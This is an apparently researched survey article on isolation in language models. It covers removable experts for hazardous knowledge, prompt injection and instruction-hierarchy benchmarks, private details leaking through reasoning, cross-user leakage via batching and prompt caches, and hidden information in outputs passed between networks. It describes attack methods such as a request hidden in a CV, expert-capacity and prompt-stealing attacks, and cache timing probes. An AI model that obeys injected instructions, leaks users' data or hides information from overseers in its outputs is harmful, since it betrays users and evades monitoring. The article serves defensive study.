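Many large language models already divide their feed-forward layers into parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token:

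$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }K} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The router scores the experts for the input vector *x*, keeps the *K* highest-scoring ones, and sums their outputs $E_i(x)$, weighted by $g_i(x)$. The name "expert" suggests that each one specialises in a single subject, and some studies partly support this. *MoE Lens* (2026) found experts in DeepSeekMoE that specialise by subject, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes some experts that focus on broad topics.

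Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tested whether a subject's experts are enough on their own. They trained a standard model with 128 experts per layer and kept only the quarter most relevant to each subject. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by about 10 percentage points, and by about 15 when they kept only an eighth. The standard model's routing mostly followed surface features, such as prepositions and proper names. They also trained a version in which all the words of a document had to share a limited pool of experts. It lost only 1 point with a quarter of the experts and 3 with an eighth, and its routing followed topics such as health and politics.

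Training can therefore separate experts by subject. This experiment shows that a subject's experts can work without the others, but not that deleting those experts would remove the subject from the model. That would require the other experts to contain no knowledge of it. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts to block risky subjects but did not test it.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, explain how experts can favour a subject without containing all the knowledge about it. In six models, they ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the output and selected the top 6.25% in each layer for each type of text, such as mathematics or medicine. Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while different types shared 15% to 24%. For each type, 13% to 23% of the experts held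 an unusually large share of the neurons selected for that type alone, and together they contained 66% to 83% of those neurons. The rest were in other experts, so deleting the experts that favour a subject would leave some of the knowledge behind. It would also damage other abilities, because those experts serve other subjects too.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to create a cleaner separation in models that had finished their initial training. They added eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that the model used much more for text on hazardous biology than for general text. In further training, the hazardous text updated only the new experts and the router, while the model processed general text without the new experts. They then deleted the new experts and applied RMU to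 the remaining model. The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU on the original model | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

Deleting the new experts, without any other step, left the models with 65% to 84% of their original above-chance score. The new experts held relevant knowledge, since deleting the same number of random original experts from Intern-S2 had almost no effect. But training had copied much of that knowledge into them without removing it from the rest of the model. Without its new experts, Qwen3.5 still scored 62.9% before RMU and 32.4% after it. Putting the new experts back then raised the score to 80.8%.

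The separation helped more during later fine-tuning on general instructions. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back, fine-tuned the whole model, and deleted them again. Scores rose to between 41% and 55%, compared with 71% to 81% for models that had received only RMU. This protection depends on the new experts being there to absorb the relevant updates during fine-tuning, and someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the reduced models directly, scores rose to between 56% and 65%, even though the fine-tuning data left out the life-science subsets.

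## Instructions, data and reasoning in one context window

A language model's context window is the text it can read at once. Developers divide this text into parts, which typically include the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, documents that a tool has fetched, and the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. All of this enters the model as one sequence of tokens, with special marker tokens to show where each part begins and which role it has, such as system, user or tool. The architecture does not enforce these roles, so the model has to learn from training examples to treat them differently.

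The roles matter because some sources deserve more trust than others. An email assistant should summarise an email without carrying out the requests in it. In a prompt injection, someone places an instruction in text that the model should treat only as data, and the model follows it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes a job applicant who hides a request for approval in a CV that a model will score. Databases once had a similar weakness, but a program can now send a database its commands and its data separately. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far.

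### Why attention does not enforce the division

A model writes its answer at the end of the sequence, where the causal mask lets it attend to everything before. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split what attention adds at such a position *c* into two sums:

$$\tilde h_c=\sum_{j\in T}a_{cj}W_V h_j+\sum_{j\in U}a_{cj}W_V h_j$$

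*T* is the set of trusted positions and *U* the set of untrusted ones. Both sums use the same value matrix and enter the same residual stream. The second sum can't be zero everywhere, or the model couldn't answer questions about a document.

The causal mask protects the vectors at the system prompt's positions, but the model computes its answer at later positions. Markers can influence the attention weights, but they don't remove the second sum. Most services insert the markers themselves so that outsiders can't forge them, but this doesn't remove the sum either.

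Full non-interference would be the wrong goal here, because a summary has to change when the document changes. Pant and colleagues require something weaker. Let *s* be the trusted instructions, *u* and *u′* two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and *D* the model's probabilities for decisions such as refusing a request or using a tool. Then

$$u\equiv u'\ \Rightarrow\ D(s,u)=D(s,u').$$

They prove that training alone can't guarantee this. If the vectors from trusted and untrusted text overlap, even the best possible reader sometimes mistakes one for the other. With equal amounts of both, its error rate is

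$$P=\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 for distributions that don't overlap and 0 for identical ones. A TV of 0.9 gives an error rate of 5%. The model therefore has to learn from examples how to respond, but any text has a practically unlimited number of rewordings and training covers only some of them.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often a trained model fails, and much the same argument applies to anything a network learns from examples. Pant and colleagues also assume, without proving it, the overlap for vectors deep in the network. They exempt designs that enforce the separation, for example by blocking attention between the two kinds of text or by letting an external program decide on tool use.

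### Measuring the separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) introduced SEP, a benchmark of 9,160 tests. Each test combines a task, a text to process, and an unrelated question with a one-word answer. In one test, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the question is what a group of crows is called. If the question is among the instructions, the model should answer *murder*. If it is in the paragraph, the model should only judge the paragraph's sentiment, and a model that does so is very unlikely to write *murder*.

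Let $y_I$ be the reply with the question among the instructions, $y_D$ the reply with the question in the text, and *w* the answer word. The separation score is

$$\frac{\#\,(w\in y_I\ \text{and}\ w\notin y_D)}{\#\,(w\in y_I)}.$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions when they are placed among the instructions, and 60 of those 80 when they are placed in the text. It leaves 20 of the 80 unanswered in the text, so its score is 20/80, or 25%.

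Without any help, the nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B), and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. Within a family, the more capable model usually scored lower. Zverev and colleagues suggest this is because it is better at doing both tasks at once. The table gives averages for the seven open models. Utility is the share of questions that a model answers when they appear in the instructions.

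| Method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best wording of the prompt | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made the models much less useful. In Llama-2 (7B), utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. The models' unaided scores may be too low, because the tests put the data in the user's message and chat models learn to answer users. A prompt that explained the roles raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 had also helped write the tests.

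These models are old, but newer ones still fail in many cases. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the configurations followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When an instruction in a tool's output conflicted with the user's request, they followed the user's request only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and configurations that did well on the first kind of conflict didn't always do well on the second.

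The first average somewhat understates how often the boundary held, because some of those scenarios also required the model to refuse in prescribed words. In the tool scenarios, several models were better at resisting unauthorised actions than instructions to change the language or facts of the answer. A test that checks only for harmful actions would miss these changes to the answer.

### Style outweighs the markers

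A model that follows an instruction in a web page may have misidentified the instruction's source, or it may have identified the source correctly and followed the instruction anyway. To find out which, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, put each passage of web text between the markers of five roles in turn and trained linear probes to identify the role. The text was the same each time, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

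Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, using a conversation about gardening. With the right markers, the probes classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. This probability was 83% without any markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as user text. In that case, the probes gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text.

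The test was repeated on 200 conversations in four models, this time with users' messages marked as tool output. The probes still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. The further a token was from the start of the sequence, the less it resembled system text, and adding system markers did not change this. This could explain why long system prompts lose some of their authority.

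Writing style therefore moves a vector in the same direction as the markers do, and it has the stronger effect when the two conflict. The true marker may still be present in other directions, since the probes were not trained on text whose style and markers disagreed. But the direction they measured does predict behaviour. Ye and colleagues put the same unauthorised request into web pages 1,000 times, with different introductions, and had an agent summarise the pages. The agent carried out the request in 2% of the cases with the lowest probe scores for user text, and in 70% of those with the highest. The introductions could also have affected compliance in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the direction's effect.

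### Irrelevant details that colour the answer

Text in a prompt can leak into a model's answer even if it contains no instruction. If a prompt mentions that a man likes yellow, a model may be more likely to say he drives a school bus. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this semantic leakage and found it in 13 models and several languages (*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, 2024).

The leakage would be partly reasonable if the detail were evidence about the person in question. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested this with 246 irrelevant details, each in three versions. The leakage persisted in the version where the detail belongs to somebody else, for example where Henry likes koalas and the model has to name Michael's favourite food.

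The extent of semantic leakage is harder to establish. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) notes that the automatic score overstates the rate because it also counts justified repetition, such as calling an object green because the prompt did. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites an analysis by Smilga in which larger models leaked more. The same paper also tests whether secrets leak. A model is given a secret, told to hide it, and asked to write an unrelated creative text. The experiment then measures how well a second model can detect the secret's influence on that text. Training a model to rank its instructions by priority is unlikely to prevent semantic leakage, because an irrelevant detail doesn't conflict with any instruction.

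### Private details in the reasoning

A model's reasoning is made of tokens in the same sequence as its answer, though many developers treat it as a private scratchpad. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested what models write in their reasoning. They invented 20 user profiles with 26 details each, such as age and health conditions. In eight situations, such as booking a restaurant, they prompted the model for one detail, which was appropriate to share in some situations but not in others. They told the models to use placeholders instead of real details in their reasoning.

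At least one real detail appeared in 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts, depending on the model. For six of the eight models, the share was about half. DeepSeek-R1 used placeholders 5% of the time, and the others about 1% or less. In a hand-checked sample, three quarters of the leaks were simple recall, such as writing down the user's age when asked for it. Every prompt in the test asks about a particular detail, which makes such recall more likely.

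Parts of the reasoning also spilled into the answer in 5.55% of cases on average, and in 26.4% for the worst model. Green and colleagues estimated these rates by searching the answers for phrases that typically open a model's reasoning. In a sample of answers, this spilling accounted for only 9.4% of the leaks. The most common cause, at 39.8%, was misjudging what the situation called for.

Longer reasoning made the answers more discreet and the reasoning less so. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers without inappropriate details rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning texts with private details rose by 12. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found a similar split with other people's confidential records:

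- In Qwen3 8B, reasoning reduced leaks in the answer from 55% to 42% of replies, but 65% of replies leaked in either the answer or the reasoning.
- Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked in its answers but exposed records in half of its replies.
- Gemma 4 exposed records in 16% of replies in its 12-billion-parameter version and 3% in its 31-billion-parameter version.

An instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference in any model. Most models also reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that searches for the original wording would miss the translations.

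Reasoning doesn't always make the visible output safer. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that the reasoning versions of Qwen models generally revealed more private information in conversations between agents than the ordinary versions did. However, its results for the four-billion-parameter pair show that reasoning alone doesn't determine how much a model reveals. Models that completed more of the task also tended to reveal more.

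### Removing or steering away the details

Green and colleagues also replaced every private detail in the models' reasoning with a placeholder before letting them answer. Across eight models, the privacy of the answers improved by 3.13 points on average, but the share of appropriate details in them fell by 8.13 points. The answers of at least some models therefore depend on details in the reasoning. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 gained no privacy, because they took the details from the original prompt instead.

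Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, changed the model's vectors instead of its text. They recorded the vector at the last input token and averaged it separately over prompts that led to leaks in the reasoning and prompts that didn't. The difference between the averages gives a direction, which they added to the vector in the last layer:

$$\hat s=\frac{\mu_{\text{leak}}-\mu_{\text{no leak}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{leak}}-\mu_{\text{no leak}}\rVert},\qquad h'=h+\lambda\,\hat s$$

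A negative λ moves the vector away from the average for leaks. The table shows the results on 2,912 prompts of the same kind.

| Model | Reasoning texts that leak, before | After steering | Utility, before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0.758 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0.106 | 0.109 |

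Steering reduced leaks in all three models, but QwQ-32B still leaked in six out of ten reasoning texts. The smallest model's low leak rate means little, because the model could hardly do the task. It is also unclear how the method works. If the change applies to the last layer's output, as the formula suggests, later positions never receive the changed vector, so steering could influence the reasoning only through the first token the model writes.

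Batra and colleagues also looked for the layers involved by counting neurons whose activity differed strongly between the two groups of prompts. The counts peaked around layers 14–15, 18–22 and 49–51 in models with 28, 32 and 64 layers, between halfway and about four fifths of the way through the network, although Batra and colleagues conclude that leakage is concentrated in the final 20% of layers. The counts are only correlational, and they didn't steer at the peak layers, so the experiment doesn't show that leakage originates there.

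### What the remedies guarantee

The most common remedy trains the model to follow an order of priority. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version, which ranks system above developer, developer above user, and user above tool. Going down the ranking, the model narrows the set of acceptable replies:

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if they have a reply in common}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

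The set $B_{i-1}$ contains the replies that all higher roles accept, and $C_i$ contains those that role *i* accepts. If the system prompt requires English and the user asks for a short answer in French, the model should reply in English and, if possible, keep the answer short.

During training, a second model wrote conflicting messages and revised them against the current version of the model being trained, and a program checked each reply. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its robustness against human testers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

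Such training makes failures rarer but doesn't rule out any particular failure, and its effect depends on the examples used. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no examples of conflict between two goals, as opposed to a goal and a constraint. Adding such examples improved two open models on a wide range of tasks they hadn't seen in training.

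*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the token embeddings. Software labels each token as instruction or data when it assembles the prompt, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees. Each pair of entries (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*), so a word's embedding as data is perpendicular to its embedding as an instruction. This adds no parameters, and no wording in a document can change the label. The model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

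In six models, ASIDE raised the SEP score by 12 to 44 points over ordinary fine-tuning with markers, mostly with little change in utility. The average success rate of injected instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, though it rose in a few combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers gave injected questions the embeddings of instructions, the model answered them almost twice as often, which shows that it uses the rotation. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among the designs their theorem does not cover, but ASIDE guarantees only that each token is labelled as instruction or data. Attention still mixes both kinds of token into the answer, and the model has to learn to treat them according to their labels. The experiments covered only single exchanges.

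CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, puts the boundary outside the model. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model processes untrusted text but can't use any tools. A separate program carries out the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

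Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a report and email the summary to Maria. The plan takes her address from the contacts list. An instruction hidden in the report may distort the summary, but it can't add a recipient, because the plan is made before the second model reads the report. If the plan had to take the address from the report itself, the program would have a record of where the address came from and could refuse to send the email. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections while keeping task performance comparable.

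This guarantee depends on the rules and the program that enforces them, not on the model recognising an injection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the plans use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow. For example, untrusted text that causes an error could change which step runs next. The guarantee covers actions but not the truth of what the user reads, so the summary Maria reads can still be wrong.

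## Requests processed in the same batch

There is no reason for requests from different users to affect each other, as there is for parts of the same context window, so strict non-interference is the right standard here.

A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can compute with them, and while the model writes text, the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Servers therefore group requests from many users into a batch, fetch the weights once for the whole batch, and return each result to the right user.

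In a standard transformer, the requests in a batch are mathematically independent. Attention mixes positions only within a request, and feed-forward layers treat each position separately, so no step combines numbers from different requests. Some methods for saving time or memory add a step that combines them.

### Experts with limited room

If most tokens in a batch go to the same expert in a mixture-of-experts model, the other experts sit idle, so some systems limit how many tokens each expert accepts. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual limit as

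$$\text{capacity}=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{k\,C\,B\,T}{n}\right)$$

for *B* requests of *T* tokens each, *n* experts and *k* experts per token. The factor *C* sets the slack. At *C* = 1, the experts have just enough room if the tokens spread evenly.

Suppose a batch holds two requests of two tokens each. The model has two experts and sends each token to one of them. With *C* = 1, each expert has room for two tokens. If expert 1 is the top choice for all four tokens and the server assigns them in order, the first request fills that expert. The second request's tokens then skip the expert layer, and only the residual connection carries them forward. If the first user had written text whose tokens were routed to expert 2, the second user's tokens would have gone through expert 1.

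Hayes and colleagues showed that limiting how many tokens each expert can process can let other requests in a batch change a model's answer. They used Mixtral-8x7B, which is unaffected by default because it has no such limit, and added a limit of 38 tokens per expert for a batch of 96 tokens. By choosing the other seven requests in the batch, they changed the model's answer to 1+1 from 2 to 1. The model had assigned the correct answer a probability of only 25.9% before the attack, and the attack failed once each expert had room for half the tokens in the batch. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept in a toy setting.

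In another scheme, expert-choice routing, each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, so each user's tokens compete with other users' tokens. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, found that this competition can reveal what another user wrote. They recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, each a common English word. But they used only the first two layers of Mixtral and replaced its routing with expert choice. They also assumed that the attacker has a copy of the model, controls the order of the batch, and can repeatedly share a batch with the victim. Their result therefore doesn't show that anyone could carry out the attack on a real service.

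### Routing in current models

Most current language models use neither scheme. In Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, according to *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu et al., 2025). *MoEBlaze* (2026) describes this token-choice routing as common in production and adds that newer work tends to avoid capacity limits because dropping tokens makes models worse. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one recent model without a limit. With token choice and no limit, one user's tokens don't affect which experts another user's tokens go to.

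Expert choice also doesn't suit models that write one token at a time, because an expert would have to choose among tokens that the model hasn't written yet (*Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*, 2026). Diffusion language models process all positions together, so they don't have this problem. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that in one such model, an average of 2.7% of tokens per layer were chosen by no expert, although a shared expert still processed them. Users of such a model could affect each other if the experts chose from all requests in the batch, but not if they chose within each request separately.

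Some new serving methods deliberately make routing depend on the batch. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token. If the tokens spread evenly, sixteen requests need about 82 different experts, and the server has to fetch them all. Oncescu and colleagues let each token keep its few highest-scoring experts and fill its remaining places only with experts that the server is already fetching for other requests. This made the expert layers 39% faster in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 15% faster in the 235-billion-parameter version, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

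The quality of a response can then depend heavily on the other requests in the batch. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics competition when each token keeps only its top three experts, the strictest setting tested on these benchmarks.

| Model | Top three experts only | With experts fetched for other requests | Normal routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 51.2% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 81.4% | 85.0% |

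A request that ran alone would have only its own three experts, as in the first column. The dependence on other requests is much weaker at milder settings. When each token kept five experts, the larger model reached 81.9% without drawing on other requests.

*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) fixes the number of experts that the server fetches for the whole batch. It estimates how much each expert matters to all the tokens together and fetches the highest-ranked ones. The preferred expert for one user's token may therefore be missing because other users' tokens needed different ones. *XShare* (2026) also selects experts for the batch as a whole. Both papers study speed and accuracy and do not establish how much one user could learn about another. Nobody can tell from a model's weights alone whether its routing keeps users apart, because the same Qwen3 model can keep them apart on one server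 and not on another.

### One scale for the whole batch

Quantisation saves memory and time by replacing precise numbers with small integers. An 8-bit integer has 256 possible values, from 0 to 255, so the software has to choose a scale that fits the numbers into that range. Dynamic quantisation chooses the scale while the model runs, from the smallest and largest values present. If the smallest is 0 and the largest is *M*, a value *x* becomes

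$$\hat x=s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right),\qquad s=\frac{M}{255}.$$

The problem arises when the software takes *M* from the whole batch. Suppose one user's request produces the value 0.5 and the largest value in the batch is 1. Then another request arrives and raises the maximum to 10.

| Largest value in the batch | Step size *s* | 0.5 divided by *s* | Stored integer | Value after conversion back |
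|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0039 | 127.5 | 128 | 0.502 |
| 10 | 0.0392 | 12.75 | 13 | 0.510 |

The first user's input hasn't changed, but the model now computes with 0.510 instead of 0.502. The larger step also removes small differences between values. With a maximum of 10, the values 0.50 and 0.51 both become 13, so later layers receive the same value for both.

The channel is narrow because only the smallest and largest values affect the other requests. If the new request had produced no value above 1, the first user's value would have stayed at 0.502. A separate scale for each request would close the channel but would require storing more scales.

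### The batch isolation checker

Someone can also deliberately build a leak into a model file. Küchler and colleagues added 19 operations to Gemma-2B, a model with more than 4,000. When a secret phrase appeared in one user's prompt, these operations could send that user another user's output or replace the other user's output. The model behaved normally without the phrase, so ordinary tests would be very unlikely to expose the change.

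Their batch isolation checker therefore analyses the model's graph, which lists every operation between input and output. It numbers the users and gives every value in the graph an ownership label. The label is a pair, made up of the lowest and the highest number among the users whose inputs may have influenced the value. User 1's inputs start with (1, 1) and user 2's with (2, 2). The model's weights belong to nobody and get the neutral label (+∞, −∞). When an operation combines two values, the checker takes the minimum of the first entries and the maximum of the second:

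$$(a,b)\star(c,d)=\big(\min(a,c),\ \max(b,d)\big)$$

The table follows two users' values through three operations that resemble dynamic quantisation.

| Operation | User 1's value | Label | User 2's value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.25 | (1, 1) | 5 | (2, 2) |
| 1. Multiply by a weight of 2 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 10 | (2, 2) |
| 2. Find the largest value in the batch | 10 | (1, 2) | 10 | (1, 2) |
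| 3. Divide the result of step 1 by it | 0.05 | (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) |

The multiplication doesn't change the labels, because min(1, +∞) and max(1, −∞) are both 1. The search for the largest value combines both users' labels into (1, 2), and the division gives that label to both outputs. User 1's output should have the label (1, 1), so the checker flags the model.

Later operations can't hide the mixture, since the minimum can only fall and the maximum can only rise. A label of (1, 5) doesn't show whether users 2, 3 and 4 also contributed, but it does show that the value depends on more than one user, which is enough for the checker to reach its verdict. The checker stores only two numbers per value, whatever the batch size, which takes much less memory than a full list of users.

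If every output has only its own user's label, the graph satisfies non-interference whatever the requests contain, because the rules assume that an operation's inputs can always affect its result. The same assumption can produce false alarms, so a flag is weaker evidence than a pass. For example, subtracting another user's value from itself always gives zero, which reveals nothing, but the result would still have that user's label.

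Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the Hugging Face website, all in the common exchange format ONNX. They proved that 361 were free of leakage between requests and found leakage in 269. The leakage came from a dynamic quantisation operation that takes its minimum and maximum over the whole batch. It seems unintentional, and Küchler and colleagues note that it may be hard to exploit.

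The other 1,050 files got no verdict because they failed an earlier stage of the analysis. Some had arrays whose sizes the software couldn't fix in advance, some had no batch dimension to separate the requests, and others used operations for which the checker had no labelling rule. These files may or may not leak, so the results don't provide a reliable estimate of how common leakage is. The sample also favoured compressed models, including the 8-bit versions where dynamic quantisation is likely.

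Each proof also covers only one set of input sizes. A malicious model could behave differently at another size, so a company would have to check every version it deploys. This is practical, since even the largest models took less than 30 minutes to check. A more serious limit is that array sizes must not depend on what users write. That probably excludes many mixture-of-experts models, which gather a varying number of tokens for each expert.

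### What the proof leaves out

The graph specifies which numbers to add, but computers round after each addition, so the order matters too. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 after each addition, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) explains that a change in the batch can make a chip divide up its sums differently, which changes the result for an unchanged request.

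These differences are tiny, but occasionally they change what a model does. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batching changes whether a model refuses a request. In three small models, automatic scoring found a change in 0.51% of safety tests. Kadadekar checked 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. In a rerun of 55 flagged cases, standard software reproduced 22 changes, while software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch produced none. This is good evidence that the order of arithmetic caused the changes.

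Kadadekar also varied which other requests were present and found no overall effect. However, the experiment could detect only differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and he could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

The information that leaks between users here is mostly about traffic. According to *CoRun* (2026), the shape of a batch depends on when requests arrive, how long the prompts are and how far the answers have progressed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker could use variations in output to infer a provider's batch size or load.

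A fixed order of arithmetic prevents this but can slow the server down. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a substantial slowdown and suggests that this is why developers mostly reserve the technique for debugging and verification. DeepSeek reports that it built software that fixes the order for its V4 models with minimal overhead. CoRun instead pads the batch to a constant size while the model generates text, so the chip always divides up its work the same way.

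Faults in the server software can be much more serious. Küchler and colleagues assume that the server forms batches correctly and manages its caches without leaks. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested this part of the system by sending many combinations of overlapping requests to two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang. They found 15 potential flaws, ten of which the developers have confirmed. Seven of the confirmed flaws corrupted stored data or broke the isolation between requests. In one case, the server reused outdated cache entries, and a user's answer contained a value from somebody else's request. None of the requests was malformed, and the server reported no error.

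The proof also doesn't cover timing. All requests in a batch move to the next token together, so one that needs more computation slows down the rest. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured this for a request with 10,000 tokens of context. Adding one request with 128,000 tokens to the batch increased the time per output token by 38.3%, to 11.08 milliseconds, and adding two increased it by 79.7%. A user who watches these times could guess that a long request is in the same batch, but not what it contains.

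### Caches shared between users

Prompt caches can reveal content through timing. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's system prompt, so a server can cache the keys and values for that text and reuse them. Reuse saves so much computation that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input in its GPT-5 models.

If users share a cache, a faster first token can reveal that another user recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Reusing cached entries needn't change the output, so a system can satisfy non-interference for its outputs and still leak information through timing. An attacker could in principle reconstruct parts of a prompt by testing guesses. The attack's effectiveness depends on the length of the shared text, model size, server load and hardware, according to *CacheSolidarity* (2026).

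In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested three providers in November and December 2025. He sent pairs of long random prompts that shared their first 95%, and looked for faster responses or reports from the provider that it had used cached text. He repeated the tests through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. By default, OpenRouter uses its own account with each provider, so the provider sees all OpenRouter users as one customer.

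| Provider | Different accounts, direct | Different accounts, through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter with users' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cached text reported in 100% of tests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | First token after 0.386 seconds instead of 0.428 | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cached text reported in 4.8% of tests | No sharing found |

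The providers' isolation seems to have worked as designed, but it separated accounts, and many OpenRouter users shared one account. The evidence is weakest for OpenAI. Its rate of 4.8% is far below Fahey's 50% threshold for detecting caching, although long random prompts are so unlikely to match by chance that even a few hits are evidence of sharing. His timing test also failed to detect OpenAI's cache within a single account, so the finding of no sharing through direct access depends on what OpenAI itself reported. Fahey tested only one model per provider, and the services may have changed in the year since.

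Separate caches for each user would remove the timing signal between users. *Mirage* (2026) points out that this would also remove the benefit of sharing common system prompts and templates, which is much of the reason for having a cache. Fahey suggests that services like OpenRouter forward an identifier for each user, so that the provider can keep users' caches separate even when their requests come from one account.

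## Hidden information in outputs passed between networks

A network's output can carry more information to another network than anyone intended, even if the two run on separate machines. A person who inspects the output may find nothing unusual, because the extra information can be in details too faint to see or in statistics spread over thousands of messages. Deliberately using such a hidden channel is called steganography, but training can also create one that nobody planned.

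### A map that contains the photograph

In 2017, Zhu and colleagues introduced CycleGAN, a method for translating one kind of picture into another. It trains two networks together. In one application, network *F* turns an aerial photograph *x* into a map, and network *G* turns a map *y* into an aerial photograph. The method doesn't need matching pairs of photographs and maps. Instead, two further networks learn to tell generated pictures from real ones, and *F* and *G* learn to produce pictures that pass this test. Another part of the training objective, the cycle-consistency loss, penalises any difference between a picture and the result of translating it there and back:

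$$\mathcal L_{\text{cycle}}=\lVert G(F(x))-x\rVert+\lVert F(G(y))-y\rVert$$

The objective was meant to make *F* represent the contents of the photograph visibly in the map, which is *G*'s only input. But maps leave out most of what a photograph shows. Photographs that differ only in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree have the same map, so an ordinary map can't bring the first term close to zero. The objective therefore rewards *F* for adding any detail that helps *G*, as long as the result still looks like a map.

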